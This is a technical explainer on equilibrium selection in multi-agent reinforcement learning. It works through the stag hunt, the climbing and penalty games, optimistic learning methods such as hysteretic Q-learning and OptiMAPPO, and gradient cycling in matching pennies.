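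Payoff dominance and risk dominance depend on different payoffs. If a lone stag hunter got 0.5 instead of −10, Stag–Stag would still be payoff-dominant, since the equilibrium payoffs would remain 4 and 1. It would also become risk-dominant, because a hunter would lose only 0.5 by switching alone from Hare–Hare, compared with 1 by switching alone from Stag–Stag. A basin of attraction also depends on the learning rule, so we need the gradient to find it.

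### Each hunter's gradient

Let $a$ be the payoff when both hunt the stag, $b$ the payoff for Hare against a partner's Stag, $c$ the payoff for Stag against a partner's Hare, and $d$ the payoff when both hunt the hare. Here $a=4$, $b=3$, $c=-10$ and $d=1$. If the hunters play Stag with probabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, hunter 1 expects

$$U_1 = \theta_1\big[\,c + (a-c)\,\theta_2\,\big] + (1-\theta_1)\big[\,d + (b-d)\,\theta_2\,\big]$$

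The first bracket is the average payoff of Stag against this partner, and the second is that of Hare.

Its gradient is the derivative with respect to its own probability:

$$\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial \theta_1} = (a-b)\,\theta_2 - (d-c)(1-\theta_2) = K\theta_2 - (d-c), \qquad K = (a-b)+(d-c)$$

Hunter 1 gains $a-b$ from choosing Stag over Hare when its partner plays Stag, and loses $d-c$ when its partner plays Hare. The gradient weighs these by how often each happens. It is positive only if the partner plays Stag with probability above

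$$p^* = \frac{d-c}{K} = \frac{11}{12} \approx 91.7\%$$

The hunter's gradient does not depend on its own probability of playing Stag, so a hunter who plays Stag 99% of the time still moves towards Hare if its partner plays Stag 90% of the time.

Both hunters learn at once, so the threshold for one hunter does not settle where the pair ends up. In the limit of small steps, $\theta_1$ changes at rate $K(\theta_2 - p^*)$ and $\theta_2$ at rate $K(\theta_1 - p^*)$. Adding and subtracting these gives

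$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1+\theta_2-2p^*) = K(\theta_1+\theta_2-2p^*), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1-\theta_2) = -K(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

So the hunters' policies become more alike, while $\theta_1+\theta_2$ moves away from $2p^*$ faster and faster. The line $\theta_1+\theta_2 = 2p^* \approx 1.83$ separates the basins. Hunters who start above it reach Stag–Stag, and those who start below it reach Hare–Hare.

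Two hunters who each start by playing Stag 90% of the time are just below the line that separates the two outcomes, and they end at Hare–Hare. If one of them starts at 95% instead, they end at Stag–Stag, because the 90% hunter's gradient is 0.4 and the 95% hunter's is −0.2, so the first hunter's probability of playing Stag rises faster than the second's falls. The starting point also affects how long learning takes. With a step size of 0.01, hunters who both start at 50% reach Hare–Hare in 7 steps, and hunters who both start at 90% take 36.

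### How often random starts reach Stag–Stag

Suppose each hunter's starting probability is uniformly random between 0 and 1. The possible starts fill a unit square, and those that reach Stag–Stag form a triangle in one corner with two sides of length $2(1-p^*)$. Its area is

$$2(1-p^*)^2 = \frac{1}{72} \approx 1.4\%$$

The formula holds whenever $p^*$ is at least one half. In half of this triangle, both hunters start above the threshold. In the other half, one hunter starts below the threshold and the other starts far enough above it to pull the first one up.

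Tang and colleagues bound the same probability in their Theorem 1. They write $a-b=\epsilon(d-c)$ with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and prove that policy gradient from uniform random starts finds the high-payoff equilibrium with probability at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1+2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}$$

In the running example, $\epsilon = 1/11$ and the bound is about 16%, more than eleven times the true figure. The bound is correct because every start that reaches Stag–Stag has at least one hunter above the threshold. It is loose because the proof counts every start with this property, including many that end at Hare–Hare. For example, if the hunters start at 99% and 80%, the 80% hunter's gradient is 0.88 but the 99% hunter's is −1.4. The pair starts below the line and ends at Hare–Hare.

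The bound exceeds the true probability by a larger factor as the risk grows. For small $\epsilon$, the bound shrinks like $2\epsilon$, but the true probability, $2\epsilon^2/(1+\epsilon)^2$, shrinks like $\epsilon^2$. The number of random restarts needed to find Stag–Stag therefore grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, faster than the $1/\epsilon$ that Tang and colleagues give as a minimum. The table shows both figures with $a$, $b$ and $d$ held at 4, 3 and 1.

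| Payoff for hunting the stag alone, $c$ | Threshold $p^*$ | Starts that reach Stag–Stag | Upper bound of Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 85.7% | 4.1% | 26.5% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 1.4% | 16.0% |
| −20 | 95.5% | 0.41% | 8.9% |
| −50 | 98.1% | 0.074% | 3.8% |
| −100 | 99.0% | 0.019% | 2.0% |

Tang and colleagues trained agents with PPO on the games with $c$ at −5, −20, −50 and −100, with ten random seeds each. The agents rarely reached the Stag equilibrium, and they reached it significantly less often as $c$ fell. This trend matches both columns, so it can't distinguish between them. Ten runs are too few to measure success rates of a few per cent, and the exact calculation gives an average of fewer than one success across all forty runs. If PPO succeeded often enough for a trend to show, it probably did somewhat better than exact gradients would. The paper's appendix describes a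 stag hunt environment with ten rounds, in which each agent observes both agents' previous actions. If the runs used it, the agents could react to each other within an episode, which the one-shot calculation does not allow.

The 1.4% figure assumes plain gradient steps on probabilities. With natural gradient, the boundary between the basins is curved, because steps shrink when an agent's policy is nearly deterministic. Numerical integration over uniform starts in the running example shows that about 2.1% then reach Stag–Stag. With Garrido-Merchán's milder payoffs, where a hare hunter always gets 3 and a lone stag hunter gets 1, the threshold is only two thirds and plain gradient steps reach Stag–Stag from 22% of starts. The update rule therefore matters much less here than the payoffs. Reward randomisation uses this dependence on payoffs by training agents under altered ones. Learners that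 anticipate each other's updates can also enlarge the good basin without changing the payoffs.

Drawing the starting probabilities uniformly at random also overstates how often neural policies would reach Stag–Stag. A newly initialised neural policy usually gives its actions roughly equal probabilities, so both hunters begin near 50%. That point lies in the basin of the risk-dominant action, the one that does better against a partner who picks at random. Here that action is Hare, so with exact gradients the hunters would reach Hare–Hare every time from this start. They could reach Stag–Stag only through sampling noise or an unusual initialisation.

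Variation among the learners, as well as their average starting point, can affect which equilibrium they reach. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games* (2023) studies two populations that learn by smooth fictitious play, in which players keep beliefs about the other population and choose better replies more often. The paper reports that, in a stag hunt where Hare is risk-dominant, more varied initial beliefs widened the range of average beliefs from which play reached the neighbourhood of the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The differences in belief eventually disappeared, but only after they had affected where the populations settled. This finding bears mainly on systems with many learners, since a pair of agents has no population to vary.

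### What is guaranteed near an equilibrium

In a Markov game with many states, nobody can draw the boundary between basins by hand. Zhang, Ren and Li instead prove that every strict equilibrium attracts all policies within a distance of at least

$$\frac{\Delta\,(1-\gamma)^3}{8\,n\,|S|\,\sum_i |A_i|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest loss from a wrong action at the equilibrium, over all agents and states, with each state weighted by how often play visits it. The distance between two sets of policies is the largest total difference in action probabilities for any agent in any state. The result applies to any Markov game in which play reaches every state, with or without a potential. The number of steps needed is at most proportional to the starting distance divided by $\Delta$, so learners that start near an equilibrium reach it faster when wrong actions there lose more.

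The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1. When the rewards are rescaled to that range, a hunter who leaves the equilibrium alone loses 11/14 at Hare–Hare and 1/14 at Stag–Stag. The game lasts one step, so $\gamma=0$, and the theorem guarantees that hunters reach Hare–Hare if each initially plays Stag at most about 0.6% of the time, and Stag–Stag if each initially plays Hare at most about 0.06% of the time. The true limits are 91.7% and 8.3%, so both guaranteed limits are about 150 times too small. Their ratio is exactly right, because in this game $p^*$ and $1-p^*$ are in the same ratio as the two losses, 11 to 1.

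Zhang, Ren and Li remark that a strict equilibrium with a larger $\Delta$ will have a larger region of attraction. Their theorem proves this only for the part of the region it guarantees, so in a larger game an equilibrium with a small $\Delta$ could still attract learners from far away. The guaranteed radius also becomes tiny over long horizons, since $(1-\gamma)^3$ is one millionth at $\gamma=0.99$. In larger games, this radius still depends on how much an agent loses by deviating alone, and not on the payoff at the equilibrium, which does not appear in the formula.

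*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) extends local convergence to learners that estimate their gradients from play. Its results apply to stable equilibria, near which the agents' combined gradient points back towards the equilibrium. Strict equilibria are always stable. Learners that start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any $\delta > 0$, if their step sizes start small enough and shrink suitably. This guarantee covers the policies the agents actually play, whereas the global results for Markov potential games mostly concern the best policy found at some point during training.

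Hare–Hare and Stag–Stag both satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one more than the other. It also does not give the size of either neighbourhood. Giannou and colleagues explain why a stronger result is impossible without further assumptions. A game can have several equilibria, and gradient learning can also settle into cycles, so the outcome must depend on the starting point. The gradient estimates are also noisy, so however close to an equilibrium the agents start, an unlucky series of samples may push them out of its basin, and they may never return. In a potential game, learners that leave one basin usually land in another, so the equilibrium they reach depends partly on luck.

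### Which equilibrium survives constant noise

Exploration destabilises Stag–Stag more easily than Hare–Hare. Suppose each hunter takes a uniformly random action a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, as many exploration schemes do. A partner who has learned always to hunt the stag then does so with probability $1-\varepsilon/2$, and Stag remains the better reply only if this probability exceeds 11/12. If the hunters explore more than one sixth of the time, Stag–Stag stops being a resting point, while Hare–Hare survives any amount of exploration. With less exploration both remain, and what matters is how easily random errors dislodge each one.

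*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) presents an evolutionary model in which more successful actions spread through a finite population, and in every period some players may also switch at random, which the model calls mutation. Consider 120 hunters who each meet all the others. If everyone hunts the stag, 10 simultaneous mutations give Hare the higher payoff, and the rest of the population follows. If everyone hunts the hare, 111 hunters must mutate at once before Stag has the higher payoff. As mutations become rarer, the probability of 111 at once falls far faster than the probability of 10, so the population spends almost all its time at Hare–Hare.

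In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), different players repeatedly play a coordination game, choosing good replies to incomplete information about past play and occasionally making mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable, typically prevails almost all the time. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), Young predicts that this is the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, note that such results typically assume large populations and low mutation rates, but that the qualitative conclusion holds for many other learning dynamics.

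Some of these dynamics, such as perturbed learning automata, are closer to reinforcement learning. These simple agents reinforce actions according to the payoffs they receive and sometimes act at random. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) cites earlier results that they can end up at the risk-dominant outcome in the stag hunt, and attributes this to the loss an agent suffers when the other one deviates.

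Garrido-Merchán computes an example exactly for log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time revises its action and the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its payoff. A larger $\beta$ means less noise and so fewer mistakes. With his milder payoffs, the process spends 26% of its time at Stag–Stag and 43% at Hare–Hare when $\beta=0.5$. The shares are 11.5% and 85.3% at $\beta=2$, and Hare–Hare's share is 99.995% at $\beta=10$. In the long run, each outcome's share is proportional to $e^{\beta\Phi}$, where $\Phi$ is the game's potential. With the payoffs of −10 and 1, Stag–Stag's potential is 10 below that of Hare–Hare, so its share is already about 0.005% at $\beta=1$.

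The reason is again how much a hunter loses by switching alone. At $\beta=1$, a hunter that revises its action at Stag–Stag switches to Hare 27% of the time, because it loses only 1. At Hare–Hare a hunter loses 11 by switching, so it switches only about once in 60,000 revisions. Garrido-Merchán concludes that more samples, larger networks or longer training will not change which equilibrium is selected, because the selection comes from the learning dynamics.

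These results describe the very long run, and real training may stop well before it. If each of the 120 stag hunters mutates with a probability of 1% per period, ten or more mutate together about once in two million periods, so a population that starts at Stag–Stag could stay there throughout training. For most training runs, the starting point probably matters more than stochastic stability. In the stag hunt both favour Hare, so the distinction makes little practical difference unless a designer can start the agents near Stag–Stag.

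The long-run results also depend on the kind of noise. Counting mutations works because a mutation is equally likely in every state. If mutations are more common in some states, an equilibrium that takes more of them to upset may still be less durable. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) changes the agents' attitude to risk instead. As its noisy learners become more risk-seeking, the stochastically stable outcome in symmetric games shifts from the maximin equilibrium, whose action has the best worst case, to the payoff-dominant one. In the stag hunt the maximin equilibrium is Hare–Hare, because the reward for Hare is never below 1 and the reward for Stag can be −10.

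In the learning process studied in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, October 2026), players explore less when they expect higher returns. Each player holds beliefs about the others' policies and plays a smoothed best response to them. After each long block of play, the player may test its beliefs against what it has observed, and it draws new ones if they fail. If they pass, it still explores by drawing new ones with probability $\xi^{f(V)}$, where $\xi$ is a small number, $V$ is the player's expected return and $f$ is an increasing function. Wang and Wu prove that, as $\xi$ goes to zero, the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest $f(V)$ among the players. If all players use the same $f$, these equilibria maximise the worst-off player's expected return.

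In the stag hunt, this rule favours Stag–Stag, where the lowest payoff is 4, over Hare–Hare, where it is 1. If $\xi = 0.1$ and $f$ rises one for one with payoff, a hunter explores a thousand times less often at Stag–Stag. The size of the basins does not matter because the paper assumes that a single player's new beliefs can lead to behaviour that contradicts everyone's beliefs. All players who test then draw new beliefs at random. One exploration is therefore enough to leave any equilibrium, and the equilibrium where players explore least lasts longest.

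So noise does not always select the risk-dominant equilibrium. It tends to do so when the rate at which agents make mistakes does not depend on how well they are doing, or depends only on how much payoff each mistake loses, as in log-linear learning. Ordinary policy gradient with a fixed exploration rate or sampling noise resembles these cases more than it resembles Wang and Wu's process, which needs explicit beliefs and tests. This is only an analogy, because none of the stochastic-stability theorems above covers neural policy gradient in a Markov game.

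The equilibrium with the highest payoffs for the players may be bad for everyone else. Wang and Wu apply their result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough past play and observe one another accurately enough, even the least profitable firm earns more in every stochastically stable outcome than in the ordinary competitive equilibrium. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly, at the customers' expense.

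### When hunting the hare is the sensible choice

One could object that learners who choose Hare have made no mistake. A hunter who is less than 91.7% sure that its partner will hunt the stag earns more on average by hunting the hare. If the partner hunts the stag 80% of the time, Stag earns 1.2 on average and Hare earns 2.6. On this view, learners that reach Hare–Hare have responded correctly to an unreliable partner, and a designer who wants Stag–Stag is asking them to risk a lower payoff.

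The objection is strong when the partner is a stranger, such as a robot from another manufacturer or a person who has never worked with the system. Training cannot make such a partner reliable, and the loss of 10 may be real damage. Even partners who trained together can be too unreliable. If a partner hunts the stag 95% of the time in deployment, Stag is still the better choice, but at 90% Hare is better, with an expected payoff of 2.8 against 2.6 for Stag. A designer can measure the partner's reliability and compare it with $p^*$ before deciding which policy to deploy.

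The case for choosing Hare is much weaker when one designer trains both agents and will deploy them together. Each hunter's partner is unpredictable at the start because it is untrained, so each learns Hare, and Hare is then the best response to the other's choice. By the end of training, the uncertainty that made Hare sensible has gone, but the hunters still earn 1 each. They could have earned 4 each without any threats or promises because, as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, joint hunting is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. If the training happens in simulation, the designer also loses only computing time when an agent hunts the stag alone, but the agent's simulated losses still push its policy towards Hare.

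## Relative overgeneralisation: when teammates' early mistakes hide the best joint action

In the stag hunt, each hunter has its own payoff, so one can earn 3 by taking the hare while its partner loses 10. Agents that share a single reward cannot gain at each other's expense, because a joint action that earns the team 11 gives every agent 11. Gradient learners then follow the gradient of exactly the function that the designer wants to maximise. They can still settle on a suboptimal joint action, because the action an agent needs for the best result may look bad while its teammates act more or less at random.

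Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define relative overgeneralisation as agents preferring a suboptimal equilibrium to the optimal one because their actions in the suboptimal equilibrium do better against arbitrary actions by the others. Each agent learns which action does well in general, but to reach the optimal equilibrium it needs to learn which does well when its teammates choose the matching actions.

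### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the standard example. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the table:

| Shared reward | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
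| **Row agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is A–A. Early in training, however, an agent's teammate picks each action about a third of the time, and the average rewards are then:

| Average against a random teammate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| **Column agent** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

C looks best to both agents, so both move towards it, and the team soon earns 5. C–C is not an equilibrium, though. Against a teammate who always plays C, the row agent earns 6 with B, so it switches. Once it plays B more than five times in six, the column agent also does better with B than with C, and the team reaches 7. It stays there because the reward falls to 6 or less if only one agent switches away from B. Claus and Boutilier observed this climb from 5 to 6 to 7 in agents trained by Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate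 of what each action earns. Exact gradient steps from equal probabilities produce the same sequence.

Small steps cannot take the team from B–B, with a reward of 7, to A–A, with a reward of 11. If the column agent mixes A and B, A becomes the row agent's best reply only when the column agent plays A more than 73% of the time. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) say in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that C–C "shadows" both equilibria. If one agent switches away from A–A or B–B while the other does not, the reward can fall to −30, but the same kind of switch from C–C never brings it below 0.

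Claus and Boutilier's penalty game is simpler. The reward is 10 for A–A and C–C, 2 for B–B, a penalty $k \le 0$ for A–C and C–A, and 0 for everything else. Against a teammate choosing uniformly at random, A and C each average $(10+k)/3$ and B averages $2/3$, so B looks best when $k < -8$. B–B is already an equilibrium, so the agents converge to it directly and receive 2 instead of 10. The game also has two optimal joint actions, A–A and C–C, so agents that have learned to avoid B must still settle on the same one.

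### More actions make it worse

Wei and Luke note that relative overgeneralisation needs at least three actions per agent. Suppose two agents share rewards and each has only actions A and B, with a higher reward for A–A than for B–B. For B to have the higher expected reward for both agents against a random teammate, two inequalities must hold, one for each agent. Adding them cancels the rewards for mismatched actions and leaves the condition that B–B has a higher reward than A–A, which is false. At least one agent therefore leans towards A from the start. Rewards in the stag hunt are not shared, so this argument does not apply and learners can fail there with only two actions.

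Adding a third action can be enough to change this, even if it duplicates an existing one. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which A–A pays 3, A with anything else pays −6, and every combination of B and C pays 0, so C duplicates B. An agent should play A if its teammate does so with probability above 2/5. A random teammate with three actions plays A only a third of the time, so the agents learn to avoid it. If we delete C, a random teammate plays A half the time, and the same learners find the best joint action. The problem therefore depends on how many of the available actions are wrong, and most realistic tasks have many.

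The chance that an agent's teammates all choose their parts of the best joint action also shrinks quickly as the team grows. If ten agents each choose uniformly at random among three actions, a given agent's nine teammates all choose the right actions about once in 20,000 steps.

### Continuous actions and shared critics

With continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, there are infinitely many wrong actions. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) studies a game in which two agents each choose a number and the reward is the height of the higher of two hills at that point. One hill is broad and peaks at 0 at (−5, −5), and the other is narrow and peaks at 10 at (5, 5). From almost everywhere, the gradient points to the broad hill. If one agent moves from −5 to 5 while its teammate stays at −5, the reward is about −8.9, so neither agent learns that the narrow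 hill has the higher peak.

Wei and colleagues tested MADDPG, an actor-critic method whose central critic takes every agent's action as input, on this game. It never reached the better peak in 50 runs. The policy update evaluates each agent's action together with teammates' actions drawn from stored past play, so it averages over the teammates' choices, as happens with the joint critics in Lyu and colleagues' theorem.

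Claus and Boutilier had found the same with tabular learners. They let some agents see their teammate's actions and learn the reward for each joint action separately. These agents then weighted the rewards by how often the teammate had played each action, and did little better than agents that saw only their own actions.

A shared critic helps if the agents use it to search over joint actions. In Wei and colleagues' Multiagent Soft Q-Learning, each agent learns a policy over joint actions but carries out only its own part. A bonus for randomness first spreads these policies across the whole joint action space, and the method then quickly reduces the bonus until each policy settles on one joint action. The method reached the better peak in 72% of runs. However, each agent must model everyone's actions, which becomes harder with every agent added, and Wei and colleagues tested the method only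 on this one-state game.

### Judging an action by its better results

Some remedies change the rewards during training, while optimistic learning changes only how agents learn from them. If the row agent in the climbing game judged each action by the best reward it had ever produced, it would score A, B and C at 11, 7 and 5, and choose A.

In Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning, from 2000, an agent raises its estimate of an action when the result is better than expected and ignores any worse result, assuming that a teammate caused it. The agent also keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher estimate, which lets a team settle on one of the two good solutions in the penalty game. Matignon and colleagues report a proof that the method finds an optimal policy in any deterministic cooperative Markov game.

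Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, is less extreme. It compares each new result with the old estimate and uses two learning rates, with $\alpha_+ > \alpha_-$:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \begin{cases}\alpha_+\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ \alpha_-\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases} \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{u} Q_i(s',u) - Q_i(s,a_i)$$

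After a worse-than-expected outcome, the agent lowers its estimate at rate $\alpha_-$, which is smaller than the rate $\alpha_+$ it uses to raise estimates. If the two rates are equal, this is ordinary Q-learning, and if $\alpha_-$ is zero, the agent never lowers an estimate.

Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. In Wei and Luke's version, every action has a temperature $T$ that falls each time the agent uses the action, and the agent accepts a disappointing result with probability $1-e^{-1/(\ell T)}$, where $\ell$ sets how lenient it is. With their default values, an agent accepts about 2% of disappointing results at first, 22% after 500 uses of the action, and 95% after 1,000. The idea is that an action's results become a better guide to its value once teammates are past their early mistakes.

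In Wei and Luke's tests on the climbing game, ordinary Q-learning found A–A in 1,661 of 10,000 runs. Distributed and hysteretic Q-learning found it every time, and lenient learning missed it once.

### Optimistic MAPPO

Q-learning with a neural network tends to overestimate values, and optimistic updates add to this. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, trained a hysteretic deep Q-network on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked and found that the most optimistic setting had the highest value estimates and the worst performance.

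They moved the optimism into the policy update instead. MAPPO raises the probability of an action whose sampled advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Optimistic MAPPO (OptiMAPPO) replaces every negative advantage with zero:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(w\,A^{+},\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A^{+}\big)\Big], \qquad A^{+} = \max(A, 0)$$

Here $w$ is the sampled action's new probability divided by its old one, and the inner clip is PPO's usual limit on the size of an update. The critic still learns from all the data, so its estimates do not inflate. A milder version uses $\max(\kappa A, A)$, where $\kappa = 0$ gives full optimism and $\kappa = 1$ gives MAPPO.

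The climbing game shows how far this goes. Under random play the average reward is −3.44, and the advantage of one sample is its reward minus that average. Before and after clipping, the average advantages are:

| Average advantage | Row agent, ordinary | Row agent, clipped | Column agent, ordinary | Column agent, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −2.89 | 5.96 | −2.89 | 5.96 |
| **B** | −2.22 | 6.63 | −4.22 | 4.63 |
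| **C** | 5.11 | 5.11 | 7.11 | 7.11 |

The clipping has to act on single samples, because if it acted on the averages, A would score 0 and C would still score much higher. Clipping single samples removes nearly all of A's disadvantage, but A still does not rank first for either agent.

Clipping also does not move a team that has already settled on the equilibrium at 7, although it can stop agents from abandoning A early in training. Suppose both agents almost always play B, and each plays A with a small probability $e$. The occasional −30 lowers the average reward to about $7 - 74e$. Nearly every step is B–B, and each of these counts as $74e$ better than average. A beats the average by about 4, but only when the teammate also plays A, which happens with probability $e$. Its expected gain is therefore about $4e$, much less than B's $74e$, so the agents keep playing B.

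The paper's formal result is correspondingly modest. It shows that an optimal policy is a fixed point of the clipped update, so agents that reach one can stay there, but not that they will reach it. The evidence that they do is experimental. Zhao and colleagues had agents play each matrix game for 25 rounds and compared the total reward with that of MAPPO and of HAPPO and HATRPO, two relatives in which agents update one after another:

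| Game | MAPPO | HAPPO | HATRPO | OptiMAPPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 175 | 175 | 150 | 275 | 275 |
| Penalty, $k = 0$ | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Penalty, $k$ from −25 to −100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 250 |

Divided by 25, the climbing scores are 7, 7, 6 and 11. Two methods that encourage exploration in general, MAVEN and a version of MAPPO with noisy advantages, also got stuck at 7. Exploring more does not help if each agent keeps averaging the rewards it finds.

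OptiMAPPO outperformed the baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. Most of the tasks use either simulated robots in which different agents control different joints, or kitchen layouts in Overcooked. In one kitchen, HAPPO's agents settled on having one agent make all the deliveries, while OptiMAPPO's agents learned to walk in a circle and share the work. OptiMAPPO learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks because it discards the information in negative samples.

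It is less certain that relative overgeneralisation explains these gains. Zhao and colleagues only speculate that some of the kitchens contain a subtle form of it. They also cite work in which clipping negative advantages led PPO to better policies by preserving exploration, but in single-agent tasks, where relative overgeneralisation cannot occur. The matrix games are better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the robot tasks are, as is a box-pushing task with a penalty for pushing alone, in which MAPPO scored 0 and OptiMAPPO scored 1.6.

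### Newer forms of optimism

MaxMax Q-learning, by Zhu and colleagues, applies optimism to what happens next. A teammate's choice affects which state follows, so each agent learns the range of states that could follow its own action, samples some of them, and updates its estimate towards the best:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max_{s'} \Big[ R(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i') \Big]$$

Taking the outer maximum amounts to assuming that teammates will do their part, and the inner maximum is the one used in ordinary Q-learning. Zhu and colleagues report that the method often beats earlier decentralised methods. Their argument that it can reach the best joint policy relies on a deterministic environment and perfect knowledge of the possible next states.

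*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives optimism from a standard measure of risk. In a one-step game, the agent scores an action by averaging $e^{\beta r}$ over its teammates' choices, instead of the reward $r$. This gives large rewards more weight, and a larger $\beta$ makes the agent more optimistic. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the score, converted back into units of reward, approaches the ordinary average. In the climbing game with $\beta = 0.2$ and a random teammate, the row agent's converted scores are 6.0 for A, 4.5 for B and 2.3 for C. The column agent's are 6.0, 2.6 and 4.3. Both agents prefer A for any $\beta$ above about 0.13, which clipping alone did not achieve.

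The experiments are small so far. In a gridworld with exact values, optimistic learners gathered at the best spot, while ordinary learners gathered at a safe but inferior one. On a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2, against 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. With ten seeds and standard deviations of 1.6 to 4.1, that is a slight advantage at most. Zhang, Li and colleagues have not yet combined the method with MAPPO, so optimistic MAPPO still has stronger evidence for deep policy-gradient learners.

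### When luck looks like skill

An optimistic agent assumes that a bad result was a teammate's fault and that a good one shows what the action can do. If the rewards are random, both assumptions can be wrong. In a variant of the climbing game, B–B pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average is still 7, but the best reward an agent ever sees is now 14, from B. In a harder variant, every joint action pays one of two amounts at random. Wei and Luke counted how many of 10,000 runs ended at the best joint action:

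| Method | Fixed rewards | B–B random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

Matignon and colleagues, with different settings, found hysteretic Q-learning at 82% with one random reward and at 0% when all were random.

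Optimistic learners can do worse than learners with no optimism. In another of Wei and Luke's games, the first joint action only determines the chance of reaching a state where the team can earn 10. The chance is 50% after A–A, 40% after C–C and 30% after any other combination that can lead there. Every action has sometimes led to the 10, so all three look equally good to an agent that remembers only the best result of each. Distributed Q-learning, which works this way, found the right policy in 2,272 runs, compared with 5,337 for ordinary Q-learning and 7,332 for lenient learning.

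Clipped advantages have the same weakness. Suppose a team in the variant where only B–B is random alternates between A–A and B–B, so that its average reward is 9. A–A then always has an advantage of 2. B–B has an advantage of 5 when it pays 14, and its negative advantage when it pays 0 is clipped to 0, so its clipped advantage averages 2.5, more than A–A's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards can mislead optimistic methods. They suggest that a $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 might help, but have not tested it in random environments.

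Zhang, Li and colleagues' definition of optimism avoids the problem in principle because it first averages over the environment's randomness and is optimistic only about the agents' actions. But an independent agent sees one reward and cannot tell whether a teammate or chance produced it. The version that learns from samples therefore assumes deterministic transitions and applies the exponential to each reward as it arrives, including any variation due to chance. In the variant with one random reward, the row agent then scores B above A against a random teammate for every value of $\beta$.

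Lenient learning copes best with random rewards because it ends up averaging them, but its leniency must decline on the right schedule. Wei and Luke tuned $\ell$ separately for each game, choosing ten million with fixed rewards, 1,000 with one random reward and 10 when all rewards were random. An agent that stays lenient for too long learns to favour actions that got high rewards by luck, and one that stops too soon falls back to C. The agent cannot tell in advance from its own rewards how noisy the game is, so the designer has to know this or search for a setting that works.

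## When learning cycles, and how regularised payoffs make it settle

Gradient learners always converge in the stag hunt and the climbing game, though sometimes to a suboptimal equilibrium. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time, and learners that start close to it drift away and do not converge.

### Laps around the equilibrium

Let the first player win 1 from the second when the coins match and lose 1 when they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities $1/2+x$ and $1/2+y$, the first player's expected payoff is $4xy$ and the second's is $-4xy$. Their gradients are

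$$\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial x} = 4y, \qquad \frac{\partial U_2}{\partial y} = -4x$$

So the first player moves towards the side the second shows more often, and the second moves away from the side the first shows more often. With infinitely small steps, $x^2+y^2$ changes at rate $2x(4y)+2y(-4x)=0$, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at a fixed distance.

When both players take steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the distance grows:

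$$x^2+y^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1+16\eta^2)\,(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step follows a tangent to the circle, so it takes the players farther from the centre. At $\eta=0.01$, players who start at a distance of 0.1 from the centre complete a lap in 157 steps. After about 2,000 steps they reach the edge, where one of them plays only heads or only tails. The projection onto valid probabilities then stops them from moving past the edge, and they keep circling at a distance of about 1/2. With any smaller step size, they still drift outward, but more slowly.

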